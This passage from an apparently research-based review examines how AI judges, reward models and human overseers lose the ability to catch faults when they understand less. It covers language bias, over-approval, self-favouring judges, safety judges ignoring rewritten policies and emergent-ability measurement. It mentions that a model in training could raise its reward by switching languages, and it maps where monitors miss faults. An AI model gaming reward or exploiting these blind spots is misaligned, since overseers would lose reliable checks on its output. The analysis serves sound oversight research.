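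This bias barely shows if one only checks which answer scores higher, but it matters once a developer sets a pass mark. Zhou and colleagues set one at each model's median score. A Skywork reward model picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but it passed 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One question was why free speech leads to hate speech. In both languages, the model correctly preferred the answer that challenged the premise, but the worse answer failed in English with a score of −4.51 and passed in Ukrainian with +3.57.

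This seems to contradict Son and colleagues, who found that good answers scored lower in low-resource languages, but both effects may be real, and they harm oversight in different ways. Son and colleagues used good and bad answers near opposite ends of the scale, so a judge's misunderstandings could only lower the good answers' scores and raise the bad ones'. Zhou and colleagues averaged good and bad answers together, and they tested languages with more training text than many of those in Son and colleagues' test.

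When all scores rise, the judge flags fewer answers, so its detection rate and false-alarm rate both fall, much as they do when a person approves what she doesn't understand. A developer can correct this by setting a higher pass mark for that language, although Zhou and colleagues show that texts mixing English and Hindi can fool the software that identifies the language. When the gap between good and bad answers' scores narrows, no pass mark helps much, because the scores distinguish them less clearly.

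Zhou and colleagues found that the models tended to give higher scores to text that was harder for them to predict, which suggests that uncertainty makes them more lenient. But language still affected the scores after the researchers controlled for predictability. Their rank correlation also can't distinguish a steady rise in scores from a sudden jump, because both can put the languages in the same order.

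If developers use these reward models in training, the model being trained may learn to raise its score by switching languages. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same bias, with pass rates that differed between languages by 14 to 33 percentage points.

### A million scores

In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) report by far the largest of these experiments. They collected 1.07 million scores from four open-weight judges in 27 languages, using nine prompting strategies, such as asking the judge to reason step by step or giving it the role of a professional translator. They ranked the strategies for each judge by average score, then calculated the average correlation between two judges' rankings.

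| Task | High-resource (English, French, German, Spanish) | Middle (Catalan, Persian, Arabic) | Low to middle (Hausa, Swahili) | Low (18 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Summaries | −0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Question answering | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

On translation, agreement fell from 0.46 in high-resource languages to 0.04 in low-resource ones, which Mehrabi and colleagues present as a sign that judges become less stable. Of the two groups in between, agreement almost disappeared in the middle group and then returned in Hausa and Swahili, which fits neither a gradual decline nor a threshold. On the other tasks, there was no agreement even in English.

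The rankings are also a poor measure of what a judge understands. They show which prompt leads a judge to give the highest scores, and two judges could differ on that while agreeing perfectly about which translations are good. Most of the texts were human-written reference answers, many of which averaged above 4.5 out of 5. Because these scores were so close to the maximum, tiny differences could reorder the seven translation strategies.

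Translating the instructions into the language of the text being judged raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. In Yoruba, Aya's average fell by 2.16 points. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, so faulty Yoruba may partly explain the drop. Even so, the results suggest that a prompt that works with one judge may not work with another. Yet *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings, found that relying on a single judge is widespread.

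Mehrabi and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in scores each factor explained. For translation, language explained 32.5%, far more than the judge (0.6%) or the prompting strategy (0.7%). But language's share dropped to 3.0% when they left out a single dataset, so the 32.5% figure is not strong evidence that judges treat languages differently.

That dataset, SSA-MTE, contains 12,565 translations for 11 African languages, all made by translation systems. The other translations the judges scored were human-written references. Translation systems do better in some languages than in others, so even a perfect judge would give different average scores across languages. SSA-MTE also contains none of the high-resource languages, so the judges scored only human translations in French but many machine translations in Yoruba. Most of the variation that seemed to come from how the judges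 treated different languages was probably due to differences in translation quality.

The same mixture probably inflates another of the paper's figures. Average translation scores differed by up to 0.13 points among the high-resource languages and up to 1.60 points among the low-resource ones. There were also many more low-resource languages, and a larger group usually has a wider range of scores.

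If researchers test a judge only on perfect answers, differences between languages must come from the judge or the translation, but the scores bunch near the top. Real outputs spread the scores out more, but people then have to establish how good each output is. Translating the same good and bad answers into every language, as Gureja and colleagues did, avoids much of both problems, provided the translations are good.

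### Fluency and coherence in three related languages

A judge might assess grammar well in a language but still fail to follow an argument in it. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (Chung and Freienthal, 2026) tests this with customer-support conversations that six models wrote to the same specifications in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. GPT-5-mini scored 100 conversations per model in each language. Chung and Freienthal reasoned that a reliable judge should rank the six models similarly in all three languages.

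The rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were stable across languages, with correlations of at least 0.70. For coherence (whether the conversation makes sense as a whole), Chung and Freienthal report correlations of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. They conclude that judgements of fluency transfer between languages but judgements of coherence don't. That would match the Spanish postgraduates, who in English caught "hot ice" more often than a reversed main idea.

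However, the average coherence scores in the same paper tell against this conclusion.

| Model that wrote the conversations | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command-R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

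The order of the models is nearly the same in all three languages. Only the top two and the bottom two swap places, and their scores mostly differ by tiny amounts. Rankings based on these averages would have correlations above 0.8, so the near-zero correlations must come from some other way of ranking the models or be a mistake. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the study is weak evidence that judges lose track of coherence first.

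Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret. The models wrote each conversation separately in each language, so a model that is less coherent in Hungarian than in Estonian would change the ranking even if the judge scored both languages equally well. Human ratings could have shown whether the models or the judge caused a change, but they existed only for 100 Estonian conversations. Three languages are also too few to show how judgement changes with comprehension.

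### Comparisons with human ratings

To draw the curve properly, researchers would need human ratings of good and bad outputs in many languages, from those with the most text to those with the least. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Native speakers rated pairs of answers in 47 language varieties for fluency, tone, local style and local facts, and they agreed closely (alpha of 0.84).

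Model judges did worse than the human raters. When GPT-4.1 graded one answer at a time, its grades implied the same preference as people's (first answer, second answer or a tie) in 42% of pairs, and this rose to 59% when it was given both answers together. The other judges improved too, which suggests that they can often detect a difference between two answers even when they can't place either on an absolute scale.

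These figures combine all 47 varieties, so they can't show a curve. Results for single varieties would be imprecise because the test set has only about 38 pairs for each. At 59% accuracy, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way, enough to hide a threshold or create a false one. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 pairs per variety.

Whitehouse and colleagues also used one of their judges as a reward model to improve a small Qwen model. Human raters agreed that the Qwen model had improved, but model judges overestimated the gain by 0.6 points relative to the human ratings.

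SSA-MTE also has human ratings for its African translations, and Mehrabi and colleagues' judges agreed with them only modestly, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.46 depending on the judge and the prompt. Because these correlations combine 11 languages, a judge could raise its correlation somewhat by giving lower scores in languages where translation systems are generally worse, without recognising which translations in those languages are bad.

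Burkert and colleagues found that their model judges' scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human scores in both high- and low-resource languages, with 100 items in each group. But their test used round-trip translation, so a judge could compare the two English versions without understanding the language in between.

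## Whether understanding an item predicts judging it correctly

Averages by language can't show whether comprehension itself makes a judge better, because translation quality and the quality of the judged answers also vary between languages. A more informative test compares a single judge's verdicts on items it understands with its verdicts on items it doesn't. Researchers can't directly observe whether a model understands an item, so they usually have the judge answer the question and treat a correct answer as a sign of understanding.

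### Answering a question and judging other answers to it

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges on 21 tasks, including exam questions, school mathematics and writing. Three models, mostly weaker than the judges, answered each question. The judges marked each answer correct or incorrect and also answered the questions themselves.

Lin and colleagues scored the verdicts with F1, which combines the share of approved answers that are correct (*P*) with the share of correct answers that the judge approves (*R*):

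F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

These are the scores of five of the judges on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions.

| Judge | F1 where the judge answered correctly | F1 where the judge answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.8 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.4 | 43.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 89.0 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.8 | 32.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 86.4 | 54.9 |

All 11 judges scored between 86 and 91 on questions they could answer and between 33 and 55 on questions they couldn't. This looks like strong evidence that a judge must understand a question to judge its answers.

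However, F1 depends on how many of the judged answers are correct. The questions that a judge can answer tend to be easy, so other models usually answer them correctly too. A judge that approves everything has an *R* of 1 and a *P* equal to the share of correct answers. If 80% of answers to easy questions and 20% of answers to hard ones are correct, this judge scores 89 on the easy questions and 33 on the hard ones, almost the same as Llama 3.1 405B. The smallest judge, Gemma 3 4B, has the narrowest gap in the table, perhaps because it fails on many questions that other models get right.

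Lin and colleagues noticed the problem and analyzed correct and wrong answers separately. The judges did well on correct answers whether or not they could answer the question, and worse on wrong answers. On MMLU-Pro, even strong judges such as Llama 3.1 405B scored only about 60% on wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly. The paper labels this figure F1 too, but F1 would be zero in a group with no correct answers, so the figure is presumably the share of wrong answers the judges caught.

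### Holding the correctness of the answer fixed

To remove the effect of easy questions, Lin and colleagues recorded three yes-or-no facts about each item: whether the judge answered the question correctly (*G*), whether its verdict was right (*J*), and whether the answer it judged was correct (*A*). They then calculated the partial correlation between *G* and *J*, which is the correlation that remains after allowing for *A*:

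*r*(*GJ*|*A*) = (*r*(*GJ*) − *r*(*GA*) × *r*(*JA*)) / √((1 − *r*(*GA*)²)(1 − *r*(*JA*)²))

For example, if *r*(*GJ*) and *r*(*GA*) are both 0.4 and *r*(*JA*) is 0.5, the partial correlation is (0.4 − 0.2)/√(0.84 × 0.75), or about 0.25.

The real values ranged from 0.13 to 0.29 on MMLU-Pro, from 0.06 to 0.38 on school mathematics and from 0.12 to 0.46 on writing. Of the 33 values, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

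That goes too far, because the partial correlation can be modest even when understanding matters a lot. Suppose a judge rejects a wrong answer whenever it can answer the question itself, and approves everything else. If it can answer half of the questions, and 80% of the answers are correct both for those questions and for the rest, the partial correlation is only 0.45. This is because understanding makes no difference to its verdicts on correct answers, which are 80% of the total. If only half of the answers were correct, the partial correlation would be 0.71.

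The values on MMLU-Pro are lower than in either example, so the link seems weak. But a single answer is a rough measure of understanding, because a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question correctly or make a mistake on one it understands. Each judge was also prompted to solve the question before judging, so a judge that had failed earlier may have succeeded the second time.

Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. This raised the partial correlation by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 values exceeded 0.5. Part of the increase is automatic, since a judge that compares everything with its own answer will be right mainly when that answer is right. Still, the increase suggests judges don't normally make full use of what they know. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved verdicts only for judges that could answer more than half of the questions.

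### Judges that approve too much

Lin and colleagues also compared the share of answers each judge approved with the share that were correct. The table gives the difference in percentage points and an average weighted by number of items.

| Judge | School mathematics | MMLU-Pro | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 5.7 | 22.1 | 33.0 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.7 | 20.0 | 28.3 | 19.5 |
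| Gemma 3 4B | 1.0 | 17.2 | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.7 | 11.5 | 28.3 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.0 | 11.1 | 23.0 | 11.4 |

The 11 judges' averages range from 11.4 to 21.8 points. Each figure is the number of wrong answers the judge approved minus the number of correct answers it rejected, as a percentage of all answers. Mistral Large 2 therefore approved at least 22 wrong answers for every 100 answers it judged on MMLU-Pro. The figures for school mathematics are small because few of the answers were wrong. The largest judges are near the top of the table, so over-approval isn't simply a weakness of small models.

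Other studies have found the same tendency. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), model judges checked feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that 12 judges, three of them trained for judging, gave ratings concentrated near the top of the scale. It attributes this to most responses seeming strong in isolation.

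An answer can seem strong to a judge that hasn't seen the evidence against it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant had found three passages, one of which gave a price range, but replied that they did not settle the cost. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, but flagged it once it could also see the passages.

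On a larger set of such claims, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the detection rate and the share of sound outputs that the judge doesn't flag, so we can convert it to *Q*, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. With the source, *Q* rose from about 0.15 to between 0.55 and 0.59. The experiment varied whether the judges saw the source, not how well they understood it, but a judge that understands nothing of a source is in much the same position as one that never sees it.

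The format of the task may encourage approval. The human annotators in *Judging the Judges* (2024) could mark an answer "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect" if they lacked the knowledge to decide, and the researchers would review it. Lin and colleagues' judges had to reply "correct" or "incorrect", with no option for uncertain cases.

Judges can also over-approve without approving by default. A judge that has solved a problem and still passes a wrong answer may have been persuaded by that answer, or may not have compared it with its own solution. The Spanish students made a similar mistake when they read both halves of a contradiction without comparing them. Not all judges lean towards approval, however. Chen and colleagues' overseers rejected most of the good recommendations.

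### Pairs with one right answer

A judge that must choose the better of two answers can't approve both. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) used pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so half of the answers were correct however hard the question was. This design removes the main problem with Lin and colleagues' F1 scores.

Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, such as how a telephone lease would affect a company's accounts. Each question took about an hour to create and check. The researchers added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered all 200, and human experts marked the answers. The researchers left out the 14% on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges, comparing each pair of answers in both orders. If a judge changed its choice when the order changed,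 the researchers counted its verdict as a tie.

The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa.

| Judge | No reference, could answer | No reference, could not | Human reference, could answer | Human reference, could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
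| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed less with the experts on questions it couldn't answer, and Phi 4 did no better than chance. This is much better evidence that understanding matters than the gap in F1.

The gap is probably somewhat too large, though, because some of the answers in the pairs were the judges' own. A judge that favored its own answers would choose wrongly more often on questions it had answered wrongly, so it would show a gap even if understanding made no difference. Krumdick and colleagues found that when the judges graded single answers, they wrongly approved their own more often than those of other models.

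Giving the judge a correct answer written by a professional closed most of the gap. GPT-4o's kappa on questions it couldn't answer rose from 0.30 to 0.83, so the pairs were not simply too hard to tell apart. When GPT-4o received its own wrong answer as the reference, its kappa fell to 0.16. A correct reference can help a judge that doesn't understand the question, because comparing two final figures may require no accounting. But *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often fail to follow a reference that contradicts what they already believe.

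### Producing a sentence and judging one

A judge may also be able to do a task and still misjudge someone else's attempt at it. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared what 14 models could produce with what they could judge on the same items. One task involved questions with a false assumption, such as "How old is the current king of France?". Another required choosing between words such as *the* and *a* to suit the context, and a third involved logical deduction.

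Many of the models were better at judging answers than at producing them, but guessing explains some of the difference. On one set of questions with false assumptions, Mistral-7B rejected the assumption in only 2% of its own answers, yet judged just over 30% of answers correctly. There were three possible verdicts, so a judge choosing at random would have done about as well.

On the word-choice task, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time, but their accuracy was 14 and 18 percentage points lower when they judged finished sentences. So being able to choose the right word didn't guarantee that a model would recognise a wrong one. However, the models had to reply with a single word or label, and might have done better with room to reason.

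The results for individual items vary too much to support a general rule. Sieker and Zarrieß calculated how much more often a model produced a correct response on items it had judged correctly than on items it had misjudged. For GPT-4o, the difference was 78 points on deduction but −36 on word choice. It was 94 points on one set of false assumptions, but this may be weak evidence of understanding. If GPT-4o was judging its own answers and always said that they rejected the assumption, its verdicts would be right exactly when its answers were.

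Some of the figures reflect formatting instead of judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 5% as a judge of deductions because the researchers' software could not read 95% of its replies.

### Knowledge of a language and judgements of safety

In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had 13 judges decide whether requests to a chatbot were safe. One of their collections, MultilingualPrompts, has 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, and about half of the items require local knowledge. They also compared the verdicts of 10 judges with those models' scores on Global MMLU, leaving out the three built only to judge safety.

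They conclude that knowledge in a language does not predict how well a model judges safety in it. Their most striking example is Tiny Aya, which scored highest on the Korean knowledge test but was the worst judge of Korean requests. That score may be unreliable, because it puts Tiny Aya, the smallest of the models at 3 billion parameters, ahead of GPT-5.2.

The same paper's conclusion is more discouraging than its correlations between knowledge and safety judging, which averaged 0.62 on MultilingualPrompts and 0.68 on an English collection. With only ten judges, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily miss a real relationship. The results still show that choosing a judge by its knowledge score would be risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, was the best judge in Korean but only seventh in Japanese.

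The judges made many mistakes even in languages they knew well. Their balanced accuracy on MultilingualPrompts was 67%, which corresponds to a *Q* of only 0.34. Comprehension may have varied little, because most of the judges were strong and all four languages have plenty of training text. That wouldn't explain the mistakes, but it is a good reason not to extend the result to Hausa or Amharic. Son and colleagues, whose test included low-resource languages, found that judges did worse on safety in those languages.

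### Explaining the unfamiliar words

Alloula and colleagues also varied how much the judges understood without changing the requests. For NovelPrompts, they collected 194 English requests containing slang or references to events from after July 2024, near many of the judges' training cutoffs. The writers aimed to make each request impossible to judge without knowing the new term. One request used the basketball player LeBron's name as a sexual euphemism. The judges saw each request with no explanation, a short explanation of the term, or the explanation for a different request.

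The correct explanations raised F1 by 0.06 on average, or about 10% in relative terms, while irrelevant ones made no notable difference. So the meaning of the explanations helped, not merely the extra text. Some weaker models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, caught up with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A lack of comprehension clearly caused some of the mistakes here.

Explaining regional terms did not consistently help judges on MultilingualPrompts, probably because they already knew most of the terms. About 3% of the words in MultilingualPrompts were missing from the researchers' sample of web text, compared with 25% in NovelPrompts. In both collections, judges were more likely to change their verdicts on requests with rarer words.

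Still, 0.06 is a small gain for requests that were supposed to be impossible to judge without the explanation. One reason is that the judges could sometimes guess from the rest of the request, and the best judge reached an F1 of 0.67 with no explanation. The judges also had difficulty with familiar words that had new meanings. When told what *LeBron* meant, they changed their verdict only 38% of the time. The gain also varied between judges, from 0.09 for GPT-OSS to a slight loss for Qwen3.

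### Understanding a rule without applying it

Many of the remaining mistakes probably arose after the judges had understood the request. Alloula and colleagues divide a safety verdict into two steps. The judge first works out what a request is about and how serious it is, and then applies the safety policy. To test the second step, they changed the policy. One version classed all mentions of self-harm as safe and all sexual content as unsafe, and another classed even neutral information on sensitive topics as unsafe.

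The new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts on MultilingualPrompts, but the judges changed only about 5%. Removing the policy also barely changed their accuracy, which suggests that they had been relying on what they had learned about safety in training. They could follow a strange rule when it didn't conflict with what they had learned. When told that any mention of a ball sport was unsafe, most of them applied the rule to texts about sport with more than 95% accuracy.

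Alloula and colleagues then replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2" but kept the same rules. The judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. With the policy on self-harm and sexual content, balanced accuracy rose from 57.5% to 68.1%. The requests and rules were the same, so the judges must have understood enough to apply the policy better than they had at first. But with the stricter policy, accuracy rose only from 54.1% to 55.9%, so some of the new verdict changes must have been mistakes.

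These experiments help explain why studies disagree about how much comprehension matters. A judge needs it to assess an answer to a finance question or a request in new slang, unless someone supplies the correct answer or explains the slang. But comprehension can't improve a verdict if the judge ignores what it understood, and a judge that approves by default will be right about sound output even when it doesn't understand it.

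## Why the same loss of comprehension can look gradual or sudden

Reading scores fell fairly steadily as readers knew fewer words, but Spanish students' ability to detect contradictions dropped abruptly between two levels of English. Simple arithmetic shows how a steady loss of comprehension can produce either pattern. The pattern depends on what the task requires, what overseers do when they don't understand, and how people score and use the verdicts.

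### One part, all parts or most parts

Suppose a medical answer has ten parts, such as the drug, the dose and an allergy warning, and the overseer understands each part with probability *c*, independently of the others. If the fault is a wrong dose that she can recognise on its own, her chance of understanding what she needs is *c*. If she can see the fault only by putting all ten parts together, her chance is *c*^10. If she only needs the gist, six of the ten parts may be enough.

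| Chance of understanding each part | One part needed | All ten needed | Any six of ten needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

An overseer whose comprehension falls from 0.98 to 0.80 can still judge the gist of an argument almost perfectly, but she has lost most of her ability to check one that requires understanding every part. When all ten parts are needed, a fall in comprehension from 1.00 to 0.99 lowers her chance of success by nearly 10 percentage points, while a fall from 0.80 to 0.79 lowers it by only 1.3. The decline is smooth, but someone who tested overseers only at 0.98 and 0.80 could easily believe there was a threshold in between.

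*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) rearranges this formula to find how long a task a model can complete with a given chance of success. For an even chance, the number of steps is ln 0.5 / ln *c*. This gives about 7 steps when *c* is 0.90, 14 at 0.95, 34 at 0.98 and 69 at 0.99, so halving a small error rate roughly doubles the length of argument that an overseer can follow. The formula assumes that nobody corrects mistakes along the way, so a reader who notices that the sixth step makes no sense and goes back to the third will do better than it predicts.

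The steep fall also depends on the parts being independent, which they rarely are. A reviewer who lacks medical vocabulary in Swahili will probably miss several parts of one answer and none of the next. Suppose she understands every part of half the answers, and each part of the other half with probability 0.8. Her average is still 0.9, but she now understands all ten parts in 55% of answers instead of 35%. In the extreme case, she understands 90% of answers completely and the rest not at all, so her success rate is 90% and the curve is a straight line again.

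*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested the independence assumption on AI agents that make long chains of requests to other software. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the individual segments, so if segments were independent, it should have completed about 35% of 20-segment chains. It completed 72.7%. Some of the difference comes from the grading, which checked only the last segment and the earlier results that later ones depended on. Still, multiplying probabilities will probably underestimate an overseer's performance on a long text.

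### What default approval hides

An overseer also has to do something with the items she doesn't understand. Let *u* be the chance that she understands an item and *a* the chance that she approves one she hasn't understood. If she always judges correctly what she understands, then

detection rate = *u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *a*)

false-alarm rate = (1 − *u*)(1 − *a*)

The table assumes that she approves 90% of what she doesn't understand and that 5% of all items are faulty.

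| Items understood | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Faulty share of approved items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 55% | 5% | 93% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 19% | 9% | 87% | 4.5% |
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 86% | 5.0% |

When her comprehension falls from 50% to 10%, her accuracy drops by only 6 points, but her detection rate drops by 36. An employer who looked only at accuracy would see a slight decline, even though she had almost stopped catching faults. Approving everything unread would be 95% accurate, and she does better than that only if she understands more than 64% of the items.

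Accuracy changes so little because faults are rare. In a test where half the items contained seeded errors, the same loss of comprehension would cut accuracy from 75% to 55%.

Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate cancels *a* and leaves *Q* = *u*. In this model, an overseer's willingness to approve doesn't affect how much information its verdicts carry, but it determines which of the two rates gets worse as comprehension falls. If an overseer rejects 90% of what it doesn't understand, a fall in comprehension from 50% to 10% lowers its detection rate only from 95% to 91%, but raises its false-alarm rate from 45% to 81%. Chen and colleagues' most susceptible overseer, which came to reject nearly all the good recommendations, was closer to this type.

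This result depends on *a* being the same for faulty and sound items. If faulty items are often clumsily written, an overseer may reject more of them without understanding them, and *Q* will be higher than *u*. The model also assumes that she catches every fault in the items she understands, but the judges that Lin and colleagues tested often approved wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves. If an overseer catches only 60% of the faults in items she understands, her detection rate falls from 35% to 15% as comprehension falls from 50% to 10%. This decline is gentler only because she already missed more faults at 50% comprehension.

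### Pass marks that turn a slope into a step

Suppose a test has a pass mark of 70, and reviewers' average score equals the percentage of the material they understand. If individual scores are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 5 points, 2% of reviewers pass at 60% comprehension, 50% at 70%, and 98% at 80%. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the shares are 25%, 50% and 75%. In both cases, the average score rises at the same steady rate. With no variation, the pass rate would jump from 0 to 100% at the pass mark, as in the textbook example in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Schmitt and colleagues pointed out that the supposed thresholds at 95% and 98% of words known came about in much the same way.

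An overseer's suspicion varies continuously, but she must either flag an item or not. Suppose her suspicion of sound items averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and she flags anything above 2, which gives a false-alarm rate of 2%. If her suspicion of faulty items averages 3, she detects 84% of them. As she understands less and that average falls to 2, 1 and 0, her detection rate falls to 50%, 16% and 2%. Detection follows an S-curve even though average suspicion falls in equal steps.

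### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about the same effect in language models since 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On tasks such as arithmetic, performance seemed flat until models reached a certain size, then improved sharply.

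*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from researchers' choice of measure. A common way to mark a sum is to give one point if every digit is right and none otherwise. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, its chance of getting a five-digit answer right is about *p*^5, the same kind of formula as for the ten-part answer.

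| Chance of getting each digit right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong digits falls in a straight line, while the share of right answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the rise look even more abrupt. With 100 questions, the model in the first row would usually get none right and appear unable to add.

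Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models of different sizes. When they counted wrong digits instead of right answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When they still counted only fully correct answers but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They acknowledge that digits aren't independent, but the formula still matched the results well. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, which were whether the output matched the answer exactly and whether the model's top choice among several options was correct.

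This explains many of the jumps, but probably not all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their scores on 12 English and Chinese tests with their loss in predicting text. On eight of the tests, including two of reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematics problems, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Scores then climbed gradually, so the result resembles the broken line from the first section more than a sudden jump. On the exam questions, the bend remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can change smoothly.

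Even the probability of the correct option can be hard to interpret. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that a multiple-choice score also depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong option. A model can come to give the right option more probability and still choose a wrong one.

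Another explanation is that the jumps are real but happen at random. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to add long numbers, hundreds of times from different random starting points. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than those in training and one that could not. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the models got larger. A researcher who trained one model per size, as is usual, might see a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on luck. The two groups also appeared on a continuous measure, so strict marking had not created them.

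They found the same split in a larger model's exam scores. They took a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, randomly reset its last layer 80 times, and retrained each version on news mixed with exam questions. With 5% exam questions in the mix, most versions scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, only some versions learned the format, and with more than 20%, all of them did. An apparent threshold in knowledge can therefore be a threshold in learning the answer format. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links some of these random jumps to the point in training when a model learns which earlier words to attend to for a task.

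Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally, conclude that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps in performance, but that others also appear in continuous measures. They add that many small, gradual changes can together produce a sharp change in performance, even if no single component changes sharply. Researchers still disagree on how unpredictable such jumps are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

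Zhao and colleagues' result gives overseers a reason to distrust smooth averages as well as sudden steps. Suppose each reviewer in a group jumps from *Q* = 0 to *Q* = 0.8 at a single level of comprehension, and their levels are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9. The group's average *Q* will be 0.2 at a comprehension of 0.6, 0.4 at 0.7 and 0.6 at 0.8, which is a straight line even though every reviewer's *Q* changes in one jump. The straight line in the reading data is also an average over many people, each of whom read only two texts, so it can't rule out such jumps in individual readers.

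### Majorities of weak overseers

If one overseer understands too little, an obvious remedy is to use several and take a majority vote. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows when this works. If there are two possible verdicts and the voters make independent mistakes, adding voters makes the majority more reliable when each is right more than half the time, and less reliable when each is right less than half the time.

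| Each overseer is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% |

If overseers err independently and each one's accuracy falls from 60% to 45%, the accuracy of their majority vote falls from 75% to 37% with 11 overseers, and from 98% to 16% with 101. The group's accuracy therefore drops sharply as individual accuracy passes 50%, even when individual accuracy declines gradually.

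A panel's ability to detect faults depends on its members' accuracy on faulty items, which can be much lower than their overall accuracy. An overseer who understands 10% of items and approves most of the rest judges 87% of all items correctly, but only about 19% of the faulty ones. When comprehension falls from 50% to 10%, the share of faults that one overseer detects falls from 55% to 19%, while the share that a majority of 11 such overseers detects, if they vote independently, falls from 63% to about 1%. At 10% comprehension, the panel's overall accuracy is still 95%, higher than any member's, because it approves nearly everything.

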